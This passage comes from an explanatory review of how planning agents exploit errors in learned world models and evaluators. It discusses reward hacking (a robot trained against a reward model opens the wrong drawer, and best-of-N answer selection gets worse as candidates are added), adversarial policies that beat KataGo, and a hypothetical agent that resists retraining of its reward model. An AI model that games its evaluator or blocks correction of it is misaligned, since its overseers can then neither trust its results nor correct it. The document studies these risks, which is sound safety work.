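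The same loss also trains the value network, where even a perfect stochastic model doesn't help. When the model draws the good state, the real outcome is bad half the time. The loss compares the two, which pushes the values of both states towards 5, until the planner can't distinguish the good outcome from the bad one.

The original MuZero avoids this problem because its dynamics network is deterministic: it always predicts the same next state for a given state and action. Voelcker and colleagues proved that, under some continuity conditions, a deterministic model can predict average values correctly one step ahead, even in a random environment. Some later agents, including an extension of MuZero for unpredictable environments, use stochastic models and keep the loss unchanged.

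Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by drawing several next states from the model, estimating how much the states' values vary, and subtracting that variance. They recommend training the value network separately, by a standard method. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved results in simulated humanoid tasks but made less difference in simulated dog tasks.

Stochastic models also did better than deterministic ones in the dog tasks, even though the simulator has no randomness. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that randomness makes a model's errors harder to exploit, as it did in the learned copy of Doom. A designer who chooses a deterministic model to avoid the faulty loss may therefore lose some protection against exploitation.

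### A vase that the model leaves out

A model can be perfectly value-equivalent and still be useless for a safety check. Grimm and colleagues proved that if part of the state, such as the background of an image, never affects the value of any policy, a properly value-equivalent model can predict anything about that part. They present this as an advantage, since the model doesn't waste capacity on irrelevant detail.

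The following safety consequence is an inference from their theorem, not a claim they make. Suppose a household robot is rewarded only for bringing coffee, and there is a vase on its route. Whether the vase is broken doesn't affect any later reward, so a model that gives "vase broken" and "vase intact" the same hidden state can still predict the value of every policy correctly. A planner can't exploit such a model, because there is no value inversion. But nobody can use the model to check whether a plan breaks the vase, because it makes the same prediction in both cases.

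If the robot breaks the vase, the cause is a wrong goal, since the plan collects exactly the reward the model predicted. If the model had predicted camera images, an engineer might have seen the broken vase in the predictions and stopped the robot. The value-equivalent model removes that opportunity, and fitting rewards and values more accurately wouldn't restore it.

Designers can reduce the problem by training the model to predict observations too, which seems to do little harm to performance. Hamrick and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with such a model and found the same overall pattern. Guei and colleagues trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into boards or screen images. Their agents played slightly better than ordinary MuZero agents in the two board games, and the results in Atari were mixed.

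A decoder can still miss things that matter. In Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball, although the agent averaged 359 points, which it could hardly have done without tracking the ball. The hidden state probably contained the ball's position in a form the decoder didn't reproduce. A decoder could leave out a vase in the corner of a camera image in the same way. If designers know in advance that the vase matters, they can train the model to predict its condition directly, but they would have to do this for everything they might later want to check.

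An unreadable hidden state also makes model exploitation harder to spot. Anyone watching the G1 robot's video simulator could see the box jump into its hand. But an engineer who inspects an ordinary MuZero plan sees only actions with predicted rewards and values, so a false shortcut looks like any other good plan.

Guei and colleagues' decoder makes some of this visible. In a Gomoku search tree, it produced clear boards for legal positions and blurred ones where the search had put a stone on an occupied point or continued after the game ended. Such moves occur because MuZero checks legality only for the first move of a plan. Guei and colleagues suggest using the decoder to look for other unfamiliar states and to design attacks that expose the agent's weaknesses.

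But blurring is an unreliable warning. MuZero's value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps after the end of a Gomoku game, so a plan can pass through blurred positions and still have the right value. The failing plans on the Wall task had predicted endings that looked ordinary, so a clear picture doesn't prove that a plan is sound either.

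## Do planners also exploit the learned evaluators that score their plans?

Planners also exploit learned evaluators, and correcting the world model would not stop this. A plan's score depends on both the world model's prediction and the evaluator's rating of that prediction, and either can be wrong when the other is right.

Suppose an engineer has repaired the robot's model so that it no longer predicts a gap in the wall. The robot's evaluator scores each plan by how closely the predicted camera image matches a picture of the charger. A white heater that looks much like the charger stands on the robot's side of the wall. The model correctly predicts that two moves lead to the heater, but the evaluator gives the predicted image of the heater a high score, so the robot parks there without charging.

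Executing a plan usually exposes a wrong prediction, because the robot ends up somewhere unexpected. It doesn't expose the evaluator's mistake about the heater, because the real image there scores as well as the predicted one. The plan therefore shows no optimism when measured by the evaluator. Noticing the error requires a separate measure of success, such as the battery level.

### Ranking plans and improving them

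A model can be good enough to choose between plans but not good enough to improve them. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *CriticJEPA* with H-JEPA, a published world model with three levels. The upper levels choose intermediate goals for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, and the lowest level chooses its movements. The standard planner uses gradient planning to adjust the actions up to 90 times. Liu and colleagues kept the model fixed and reset the simulator to the same saved state before executing each plan. They compared the predicted distance to the intermediate goal with the actual distance, both measured between image features.

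Over 720 saved states, the first ten adjustments reduced the real distance from 25.3 to 23.0, but after 90 adjustments it was 23.4. The predicted distance kept falling, so the optimism rose from 8.6 to 16.7 over the whole search.

They also tested how well the same model ranks plans from different sources. At each of 300 states, they executed eight plans recorded in similar situations, eight from separate gradient searches, and eight from a network that proposes plans.

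| Source of the plans | Correlation between predicted and real ranking | How often the model picked the best of eight (chance: 12.5%) | Real distance for the plan it picked | Mean optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Proposal network | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model ranked recorded plans usefully, but it did no better than chance on plans that the search had optimised against it. The optimised plans may have been closer in quality, which would make them harder to rank, but this can't explain why the model's mean optimism about them was nine times as high as for the recorded plans. The search was still worth running, because the plan picked from its results ended closer to the goal than the one picked from the recordings.

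Liu and colleagues explain the difference with a simple identity:

predicted cost = real cost − optimism

Ranking a fixed set of plans goes wrong only if the evaluator underestimates the cost of some plans more than others. A planner that changes the plans can lower the predicted cost by lowering the real cost or by increasing that underestimate, and the gradient combines both effects. Even a small error can redirect the search if it changes steeply with the actions. Similarly, the false gap in the wall does harm only when the planner can invent unrecorded routes. In the maze, failed runs placed 2.3% of their top-level goals inside walls, compared with 0.9% in successful runs.

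These are prediction errors. Liu and colleagues applied the same distance measure to predicted and real images, so their results would not show a fault in the measure itself, such as the confusion between heater and charger. But the same reasoning applies to evaluators, because a gradient search lowers the whole score, whether the error is in the prediction or the evaluator.

Their remedy uses the world model mostly to rank plans. The proposal network learns from recordings, treating the place each stretch of actions reached as the goal. At each level it proposes 100 or 200 plans, and the world model picks one. A second version starts with fewer proposals and adjusts each five times by gradient planning before the model picks, with a penalty for moving away from the original proposal.

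In the maze, the standard planner succeeded in 67.6% of episodes. Ranking proposals without adjusting them succeeded in 78.7%, and ranking them after five adjustments succeeded in 89.1%, with about a twenty-sixth of the standard planner's computation. Executing a single proposal without ranking succeeded in only 44.7%, so ranking with the model helped a lot. More adjustments brought no further gain. In a test with one of the trained models, success was 94.7% after two adjustments and 90.7% after twenty, a difference that could be chance.

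The proposals resemble recorded behaviour, as MuZero's policy prior resembles past play, so this planner would probably do poorly on a task that needs a manoeuvre nobody recorded. It also depends on good recordings. With a three-level model of Push-T, it reached only 22.7%, though the standard planner reached only 9.3%.

### The right action on the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) isolated the evaluator by training a robot policy in a hand-built simulator instead of a learned world model. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They scored its attempts with Robometer, a published reward model that estimates the probability of success from eight camera frames and an instruction. The simulator's record of the drawers' positions showed which one the robot had opened.

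Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer, which was the wrong one, in 14.1%. Training against Robometer, a learned reward model, raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which could be due to chance. Robometer therefore caused most of the extra failures, and a second reward model had the same effect. On a real robot arm, policies trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% for the original policy and 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's signal.

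An engineer could easily have missed this, because success went up and Robometer separated successes from failures well, with an AUROC of 0.85. But most failures achieved very little, which made them easy to recognise. When Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures, the AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing.

### Which mistakes does training reinforce?

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Suppose training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the initial policy. The best possible policy then gives each attempt a probability proportional to

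(its probability under the initial policy) × e^(score/β)

When β is large, the policy changes only a little, and an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. In the drawer task, any attempt can replace any other, so the relevant comparison is the average over all attempts, which was 0.32. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, so both became more common and replaced attempts that achieved little.

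If every attempt scored the average for its outcome and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts, and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. Wrong-drawer failures can increase even if the evaluator doesn't score them above successes. With a small β, the outcome with the highest individual scores makes up most of the attempts. In two runs with a more restricted policy, that outcome was the wrong drawer, and the success rate fell.

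Luo and colleagues also used the rule to correctly predict the effects of training in advance. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a similar cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed mainly with stacking the right cube. The researchers scored the initial policy's attempts in three arrangements and predicted that training would increase decoy stacks in only one. In that arrangement, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, and in the other two they disappeared. Across both tasks, the rule was correct for all nine sets of training runs, including seven whose results the researchers had predicted in advance.

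To use this check, though, someone must already have thought of the failure and labelled examples of it. In the robot example, they would have to suspect that the robot might confuse the heater with the charger.

When the check predicts trouble, Luo and colleagues change the reward. After each attempt, they copy the simulator's state, put every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, and have Robometer score new images of the scene. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then appears to have achieved nothing, and the average score of wrong-drawer failures falls from 0.61 to 0.19. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the true signal. A simpler rule, giving no reward if any other object moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. The repair needs a simulator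 in which engineers can move objects at will, and a learned video model doesn't readily allow that.

Learned evaluators can also mislead the training of a world model. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained video models to produce clips that two general-purpose reward models would rate highly. The clips that scored higher than they deserved included some in which blur hid physical defects, some with almost no movement, and some with impossible physics. However, the scores hardly rose during training, so this is clearer evidence that the evaluators have flaws than that longer training exploits them.

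### Language models that search for a high score

Language models provide much more evidence about evaluators. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a question and returns the one that a reward model scores highest, so N sets the amount of search. The reward model scores complete answers, so the search doesn't depend on predicting what happens next.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton established the basic pattern in 2022. As selection against a reward model grew stronger, the true quality of the answers first rose and then fell. Their work left open how the turning point depends on the data used to train the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers and used each one to choose among up to 8,192 candidates. A larger reward model took the place of human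 judges. In their theoretical model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality among answers, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a question. K is the KL divergence from the model's usual answers. For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1 when N is large. Once K exceeds the second term, more search no longer raises the limit. With ten times as many comparisons, it is therefore worth sampling roughly ten times as many candidates, but the limit rises very slowly. In the experiments, the highest quality reached at any N grew with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts, although log M fitted almost as well.

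Accuracy can fall steeply as the number of candidate answers grows. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a small language model and a small reward model on school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On a set of harder reasoning problems from other fields, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The optimizer's curse by itself only makes the chosen answer worse than its score suggests, so it doesn't explain why accuracy fell as candidates were added.

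Subtracting a penalty for unusual answers reduced the fall. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and its prediction error is the penalty. With the penalty, accuracy on the school problems peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 candidates. On the harder problems, using the penalty alone worked best, with 22.1% accuracy at 512 candidates. Similar warning scores failed on the Wall task, perhaps because CEM moves step by step towards plans whose predicted endings look ordinary, while best-of-N only picks from independent samples.

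A designer can also avoid always picking the highest-scoring answer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) recommends picking an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely, and tuning the amount of randomness. The tuning requires some examples with known true quality, so designers still need an independent measure of success.

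### When the evaluator is good enough

Beam search uses the evaluator earlier, to score unfinished answers and keep only the most promising ones. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compared two evaluators on 5,975 questions, using three language models and the same search. One evaluator was the language model's own confidence in its text, and the other was a process reward model, a network trained to judge individual steps of reasoning. With confidence scores, widening the search from one path to four lowered accuracy by 5.4 and 3.9 points for two models and made no difference for the third. With the process reward model, it raised accuracy for all three, by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

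They estimate the largest useful number of candidates as

1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

where Δ is the difference in true quality between right and wrong candidates and σ is the standard deviation of the evaluator's error. If Δ equals σ, the formula allows only two candidates, but if Δ is three times σ, it allows 91. A modest improvement in the evaluator can therefore justify a much longer search.

The formula assumes that only one candidate is right, however many there are. If a fixed share of candidates were right, independent errors could not make the search do worse than a random pick. The drop in performance with confidence scores therefore suggests that the errors depend on the answer, such as scores that are too high for fluent but wrong steps.

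Evaluators can also do harm by discarding good partial answers. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), beam search with a learned verifier initially solved over 20 percentage points more school mathematics problems than independent sampling. With 32 full answers, it solved about five points fewer, and the deficit was larger on harder problems. The verifier had often ranked every path that could still succeed below paths that couldn't. A problem counted as solved if any final answer was right, so independent sampling got credit for right answers that a user would still have to identify. Guided search mostly kept improving with more samples, but more slowly than independent sampling.

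More detailed evaluation can delay or prevent the levelling-off. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a method that checks answers to web-research questions against a list of smaller questions that each need evidence. Its accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16 and was still rising, while methods that gave each answer a single overall score levelled off.

In the clearest counterexample to this worry, maximising a learned evaluator's score improved solutions even with no limit on the search. *P(Yes)* (Stambler, 2026) scored complete solutions to logic puzzles by a frozen language model's probability of answering "yes, this is correct". A search that changed the solutions to raise this score increased the number of fully solved puzzles from 2 to 30 out of 128. For 51 small puzzles, Stambler could score every possible solution, so no search could have found a higher score. The highest-scoring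 solution was wrong for most of these puzzles, but it was right for 21, compared with 2 for the starting solutions. This can happen when wrong answers rarely score higher than the right one, even if many puzzles have at least one that does.

Having the same evaluator judge the same answers again doesn't correct its consistent mistakes. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had language models repeatedly judge 128 of their own answers per question. Averaging many judgements helps if a model ranks a wrong answer above a right one only a third of the time, but not if it makes the same mistake every time. The researchers estimate that consistent mistakes account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error that would remain with unlimited judging. Even with their improved method, the models chose a right answer 14.3 percentage points less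 often than one was available, averaged over six tests. These results don't settle whether a more capable agent would want to correct its evaluator.

### Blind spots in Go programs

KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, searches much as MuZero does but uses the real rules, so it never mispredicts how a move changes the board. However, its value network, which evaluates positions, seriously misjudges some of them.

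Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, with permission to run KataGo's network on any position. The opponent learned to lure it into a position where a large ring of its stones is about to die, a danger that KataGo recognises too late. The same opponent loses to human amateurs, who handle the ring easily. It beat KataGo in every game when KataGo didn't search, in 95.7% of games at 4,096 simulations per move, and in 72% at ten million. (The first two figures are for a version with a patch against an earlier trick.)

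More search therefore helped KataGo, but far less than one might expect for a program that already plays well above human level at 4,096 simulations. One likely reason is that KataGo's search assumes the opponent plays as KataGo would, so it rarely explores the strange moves that set up the trap.

Retraining has not solved the problem either. KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a new opponent that won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 simulations. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an opponent took turns learning to beat each other. The last opponent still won 42% of games at the same search budget. Replacing KataGo's neural network with another type, a vision transformer, did not remove the weakness, so they suspect that self-play training is the cause.

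In the experiments on robots and language models, the agent's own search or training selected the evaluator's errors. In Go, an outside opponent found the errors in KataGo's evaluator, and once KataGo was in the opponent's trap, searching longer made it lose less often. The Go results therefore support premise 1, that learned models keep errors, and extend it to the evaluator of a superhuman program, but they don't support premise 3, because KataGo's stronger search did not steer it toward the error.

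They do weaken one reason for confidence in MuZero, which is that it corrects its networks by training on its own games. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to remove easily discovered weaknesses, but an agent learns little about positions that neither side ever tries to reach. KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions only after the outside opponent had exposed the weakness.

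## Would more capable agents exploit their own models, more, or less?

Premise 4 is that world models will not improve fast enough to make up for stronger search. People who doubt it give three reasons: models improve along with planners, agents learn from their mistakes, and a capable agent would not want to fool itself. All three reasons carry some weight for errors in the world model, but much less for errors in the evaluator.

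### Do better models keep up with stronger planners?

To keep the risk of exploitation steady, a model's flaws must become rarer as fast as the planner's search gets longer. In the earlier example of a model with a rare flaw, if the model wildly overrates one plan in 1,000, a random search of 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of finding such a plan. If a better model overrates only one plan in 10,000, the chance drops to 10%, but it returns to 63% if the planner compares 10,000 candidates. If the planner moves towards high predictions, as CEM does, the flaws may have to become rarer even faster.

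The best evidence that larger models help comes from robotics. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. They planned with CEM, using the same settings for every model size. On a real robot arm, success generally rose with size. The 8-billion-parameter model lifted objects in 50% of attempts, and the 4-billion-parameter model in 30%. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident.

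The result is more encouraging because CEM had no policy prior in these tests to keep its search close to familiar behaviour. But Zholus and colleagues measured success, not optimism, so the larger models may simply have predicted ordinary movements better without being any harder to exploit.

Sometimes a larger model doesn't help. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested how far ahead a model can guide a simulated robot arm. They compared five steps of an expert's demonstration with 100 random five-step alternatives, scoring each by how close its predicted path came to a target later in the demonstration. Their most consistent model ranked the expert's actions above at least 90% of the alternatives for targets up to ten steps ahead, but whole tasks took 16 to 53 steps. A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions without extending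 this range. Even with more accurate predictions, the planner was still comparing five-step paths with a target that none of them could reach.

A model can also become more accurate without becoming harder to exploit. Tian and colleagues recalculated the statistics that LeWM's TwoRoom model uses to rescale its internal signals. This cut its prediction error on held-out recordings from 0.066 to 0.012, yet CEM's adversarial rate went from 7% to 10%. The increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the large decrease one might expect with a fifth of the error.

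Other experiments kept the model or evaluator fixed and strengthened the agent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied selecting answers with a reward model, also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation but did not exploit the reward model more. For both sizes, true quality peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation. However, the comparison applied equal optimisation to both, and a more capable agent might search harder.

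| Study | What grew | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zholus and colleagues | World model, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters | Planner settings | More successes on a real robot |
| Alrasheed and colleagues | Predictor, 81-fold | Planner and evaluator | Better predictions, same useful range |
| Tian and colleagues | Candidates per round, from 300 to 900 | World models | Success from 39% to 45% on Wall, 64% to 59% on Cube, 77% to 76% on TwoRoom |
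| Liu and colleagues | Starting candidates at the lowest level, from 100 to 500 | World model | Average success 72% before, 70% after |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* | Language model, from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters | Reward model | Quality peaked at almost the same point |

None of these studies tested premise 4 directly, which would require enlarging the model and the search together and measuring optimism. Such a test would also have to separate failures caused by the model from those caused by the planner. Yin and colleagues blame the model for a failure only if no other planner with the same model, evaluator and budget would avoid it. By that standard, many failures are due to the planner. Liu and colleagues ran one planner three times on the same 50 maze tasks, changing only its random starting plans. Each run solved between 68% and 80% of the tasks, but 92% were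 solved in at least one run.

### Which errors remain in larger models?

Zholus and colleagues fitted their models' average prediction error to a formula:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

C is the computation used in training, and A, α and γ are constants that describe how quickly the error falls. E is the error that would remain with unlimited computation but the same data and training method. They estimate E at about 0.2 for recordings of a real robot and 0.17 for simulated kitchens, and say their models are already close to those limits. They expect further progress to depend more on varied recordings than on extra parameters alone.

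E is an average over recorded actions, so it doesn't measure how much harm the remaining errors do when a planner searches for them. Some of E may come from detail that nobody could predict and that no plan depends on. E can also fall when the training method improves. On a task where the arm had to go around an obstacle, models trained on two-step predictions gave erratic results, and one with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. After further training on ten-step predictions and sharper images, E fell and larger models did reliably better.

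Errors over long horizons therefore come partly from training, and engineers can reduce them. But agents that plan further ahead need more accurate models. Under the safe horizon in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, for a fixed tolerance, a plan ten times longer requires the worst-case error to be roughly a hundred times smaller.

Errors on rare events are harder to fix by making the network larger, because it can't learn much about something missing from its data. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), researchers rebuilt the learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from 10,000 rows of recorded data, none of which showed a fall. The new simulators were accurate on held-out recordings. Policies trained in them fell in at most one simulated episode in 512, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a conventional physics simulation.

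The simulated states and commands of these policies were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the original developers' policy. A more capable agent could go further, since it can create situations that nobody has recorded because they have never occurred. For example, a robot that can build, rather than only drive, may create rooms unlike any in its data.

Other people and programs add to the problem because they react to what the agent does. Suppose a self-driving car learns from recordings that other drivers brake when the car edges into their lane. If it starts doing this routinely, they may stop braking, and a model that was right about the recordings becomes wrong because the car relied on it. An opponent can also search for errors deliberately, as the program trained against KataGo did. Even in ordinary computer chess, both programs sometimes predict a small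 advantage for themselves. Each steers towards positions it rates highly, so the game tends to reach positions where their evaluations disagree.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) assumes that no amount of data or model size will make a simulator a perfect copy of reality. It proposes training the simulator in a game against an adversary that looks for the policy whose simulated value differs most from its real value. The simulator then improves where its errors matter most for planning. A policy's real value is hard to determine, especially if the policy is too dangerous to run.

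### What can experience correct?

An agent that keeps learning can use its mistakes to correct many of its model's errors. After the robot hits the wall, it can add the collision to its data, retrain its model and stop predicting a gap. Some robot training methods already work this way. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which retrains its simulator on the attempts of each updated policy because a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits. The G1 team's repair loop did much the same by hand.

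People and companies also manage with very incomplete models of the world. They try things, keep what works and copy what works for others. A more capable agent should learn more from each mistake, so its everyday errors may not last long.

An agent can learn from its model's mistake only if the mistake hurts its performance in a way it notices and it gets another chance. A robot that misjudges doorways can try again many times, but one that wrongly predicts it can drive down a staircase may be too damaged by the fall to try again.

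Suppose an agent's model contains 20 errors that could mislead it, and the agent corrects each one after a single failure. If each failure wastes an hour, the agent loses 20 hours and then plans well. But if one failure kills somebody, the other 19 corrections don't make up for the death. Faster learning wouldn't have prevented it, since the agent already needs only one failure to correct each error.

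Capable agents are likely to face more decisions of this kind, because people will want to use them for large and unfamiliar projects. A firm that asks an agent to design a dam will build it only once, so it can't average over several attempts. On the other hand, a capable agent can run a small test before relying on a step, though it will do so only if something makes it doubt that step. It could drive slowly up to the wall before planning a route through it, or build a scale model of the dam.

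Uncertainty-aware planning is supposed to supply that doubt. The planner lowers a plan's score when the model's predictions for it are uncertain, which is often measured by how much several versions of the model disagree. This works when the uncertainty is high in the places where the model is wrong. It helped with Schneider's cart, and Chen and colleagues got a small gain from their penalty on hallucinated clips. It works less well when every version has learned the same mistake, as on the Wall task. Missing data can also make a model too pessimistic. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* rebuilt the ANYmal simulator with five output heads, using the same recordings, which contained no falls. The rebuilt simulator predicted a fall in every episode by about step 17. One policy trained in it stood still, and another fell every time.

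### Would a capable agent want to fool itself?

A person who wants to reach a charger gains nothing from believing in a gap that isn't there. An agent clever enough to know that its model has errors could be suspicious of plans that look too good, and avoid searching in ways that turn them up.

Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, think whether more capable agents exploit their own models more depends on what the agents are trying to do. In one of their thought experiments, a mother has a child who keeps getting into trouble at school. She can make the child care either about doing whatever she would rate as hard work and good behaviour, or about actually working hard and behaving well. Both versions of the child would act alike at first.

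A child who wants his mother to rate his plans highly and a child who wants to work hard behave more differently as they get cleverer. Suppose the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve spending time near him. The child who wants high ratings learns to exploit this. With enough intelligence, he might find an argument, or even a meaningless string of symbols, that produces an absurdly high rating in his model of his mother. The child who wants to work hard has no use for the string, because writing it on a blackboard isn't hard work.

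The researchers conclude that engineers should not build agents that aim to get a high evaluation, or agents that search through all possible plans for the one with the highest score. In their view, a better evaluator would not fix this design, because the agent would still use its intelligence to look for mistakes in the evaluator while the designers tried to remove them. One proponent was about 90% confident that we won't train an evaluator that is secure against the agent it judges, even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter than the agent.

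They accept that the hard-working child can still make mistakes. That child might read about neurosurgery, decide that an operation would improve its concentration, and ask a friend to perform it. The plan is terrible, and the child chose it because of a mistake in its world model. But the child was not looking for plans that exploit its own mistakes, so it should come across fewer such plans.

Critics answer that an agent can find such mistakes without looking for them. Suppose an agent values diamonds, but its learned idea of a diamond also covers a fake that is much easier to make. A good general-purpose search for ways to get "diamonds" will find the fake because it scores better, and the agent won't regard this as cheating. Defenders reply that the agent has learned how to get real diamonds and will ask questions about those, such as how they form and who sells them. It would have no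 particular reason to investigate a different manufacturing process. That seems plausible for an agent that builds on methods it knows, but less so for one that looks for the easiest way to make as many diamonds as possible.

Other critics doubt that designers can always avoid this kind of search. If a task is new, there may be no behaviour to imitate and no safe way to practise, so the agent has to plan using a learned estimate of success. Designers may also not know which values they want an agent to have. They might only want it to do a piece of research and stop, and checking its plans may work better for that than trying to give it the right values.

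Both sides can agree about the simplest designs. One defender accepted that an agent that uses tree search to pick the action with the highest learned value is optimising that value. CEM and gradient planning are also of this type. They keep whatever scores well, which was enough to produce the failures on the Wall task without any goal of fooling the model.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) says that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model if it is trained to raise the helper's output, and less likely if it pursues a goal largely independent of that output. More computing power to develop an exploit also raises the risk. By this account, greater capability makes exploitation more likely in agents that aim to raise the helper's output, but not necessarily in agents with other goals.

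In the maze tests by Liu and colleagues, a planner that made only small adjustments to its proposals beat the standard one, so limiting the search doesn't always reduce performance. But the designers set that limit, so these experiments can't show whether an agent that understood its own weaknesses would restrain itself.

### Errors that an agent has no reason to fix

Even an agent that wants to avoid mistakes needs some way to notice them. For any plan it executes, its total error splits into two parts:

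predicted score − true value = optimism + evaluator error

Optimism is the predicted score minus the score of the real outcome. The evaluator error is the score of the real outcome minus its true value to the designers. An agent can calculate its optimism after carrying out each plan, but it needs another measure of success to calculate the evaluator error.

When the robot hits the wall, it scores 0 instead of the predicted 0.81, and the whole error is optimism. It has failed by its own standard, so it has good reason to improve its model. Now suppose it parks at the heater that looks like a charger, and the evaluator gives both the predicted and the real image a score of 0.9. The optimism is zero and the evaluator error is 0.9. The robot has no reason to change anything, because it has succeeded by its own standard.

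This asymmetry matters more as agents become more capable. A capable agent can find and repair errors in its world model, and has reason to because they hinder its plans, but it has no such reason to repair its evaluator. It may even work out that its designers would call the heater a mistake and still not care, because its evaluator gives their view no weight.

Current planners can fail often even when their predictions are good. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced their learned model with the real simulator, so that every prediction was exact. The planner still looked only five steps ahead and chose the plan that came closest to its target. When they moved the target from five to twenty steps ahead, success fell from 92% to 41%. The learned model reached 40% at that distance, so exact predictions made almost no difference. A good plan sometimes has to move away from the target first, for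 instance to get the gripper into position, and scoring plans by distance penalizes this.

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found a fault in the planner's cost in a reproduction of LeWM on TwoRoom. The cost was the squared distance between the predicted features and the goal's features. It stopped rising about 80 units from the goal and fell beyond about 120 units, so from there the planner could lower it by moving farther away. The model's predictions were fairly good well beyond the planning horizon. When Singh replaced only the cost, success on distant goals rose from 26% to 98%.

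In both cases the researchers discovered the problem because they had a separate record of whether the task was done. The planner's own cost would not have revealed it. The problem was also quite easy to fix once identified, so errors of this kind need not persist while people can still measure the right outcome.

Experience can correct some learned evaluators. For example, an agent can compare its value network's estimates with the rewards it later receives. Chang and colleagues' planner failed because of errors in such a network, which an agent could discover from experience. The asymmetry applies to whatever the agent uses as its final standard, such as a reward model or the distance to a goal image.

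Designers can try to correct that final standard as the agent learns. Suppose people can judge any outcome correctly, but collecting their judgements for every outcome is too expensive. The designers train a reward model on a sample of judgements, and whenever the agent finds a way to get high reward for a bad outcome, they add new judgements and retrain. Some alignment researchers worry that this fails when the agent can plan. The agent might find such an outcome inside its world model, with no trial and error, and carry out a disastrous plan before anyone has judged anything like it.

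Such an agent might also foresee that people will change its reward model. The change could lead to results that the current reward model rates as worse, so the agent would have a reason to prevent it. The robot experiments don't show this happening, and their planners couldn't represent such a plan. The argument is about agents that know how their own training works.

The proposed remedies resemble those for world models and have similar weaknesses. Designers could penalise outcomes unlike any the reward model has seen, but then the agent has a reason to stop the world from changing. They could train several reward models and use the average or the lowest score, which fails if all of them share a mistake. They could keep the agent close to ordinary sequences of actions, but it would then lose much of what makes it useful. Reward models may also become robust enough as they get larger, though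 the highest-scoring of all the outcomes the agent can bring about would have to be acceptable.

An imperfect world model and a limited planner make an agent less effective, but they don't push it towards any particular wrong goal. The robot at the wall, for example, is still trying to reach the charger. On a more relaxed view, approximation errors therefore need not matter. But this underestimates the danger of the attempt, since a heavy machine can do a lot of damage while failing. And if the agent's evaluator is learned, approximation errors in it can give the agent a wrong goal.

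### Incompetent and competent failure

An agent fails incompetently when its plan doesn't work, like the robot that hits the wall, and competently when the plan works but the outcome is bad, like the robot that parks at the heater.

In most of the evidence on world models, agents fail through incompetence. CEM's plans ended on the wrong side of the wall, the G1's hand closed on nothing, and the ANYmal policies fell over. None of these agents skillfully achieved some other, unintended outcome. Failures like these should become less common as models improve and agents learn from experience, and RoboJEPA's results suggest they will. The remaining failures are likely to involve rare events and new situations, where a single failure may be very damaging.

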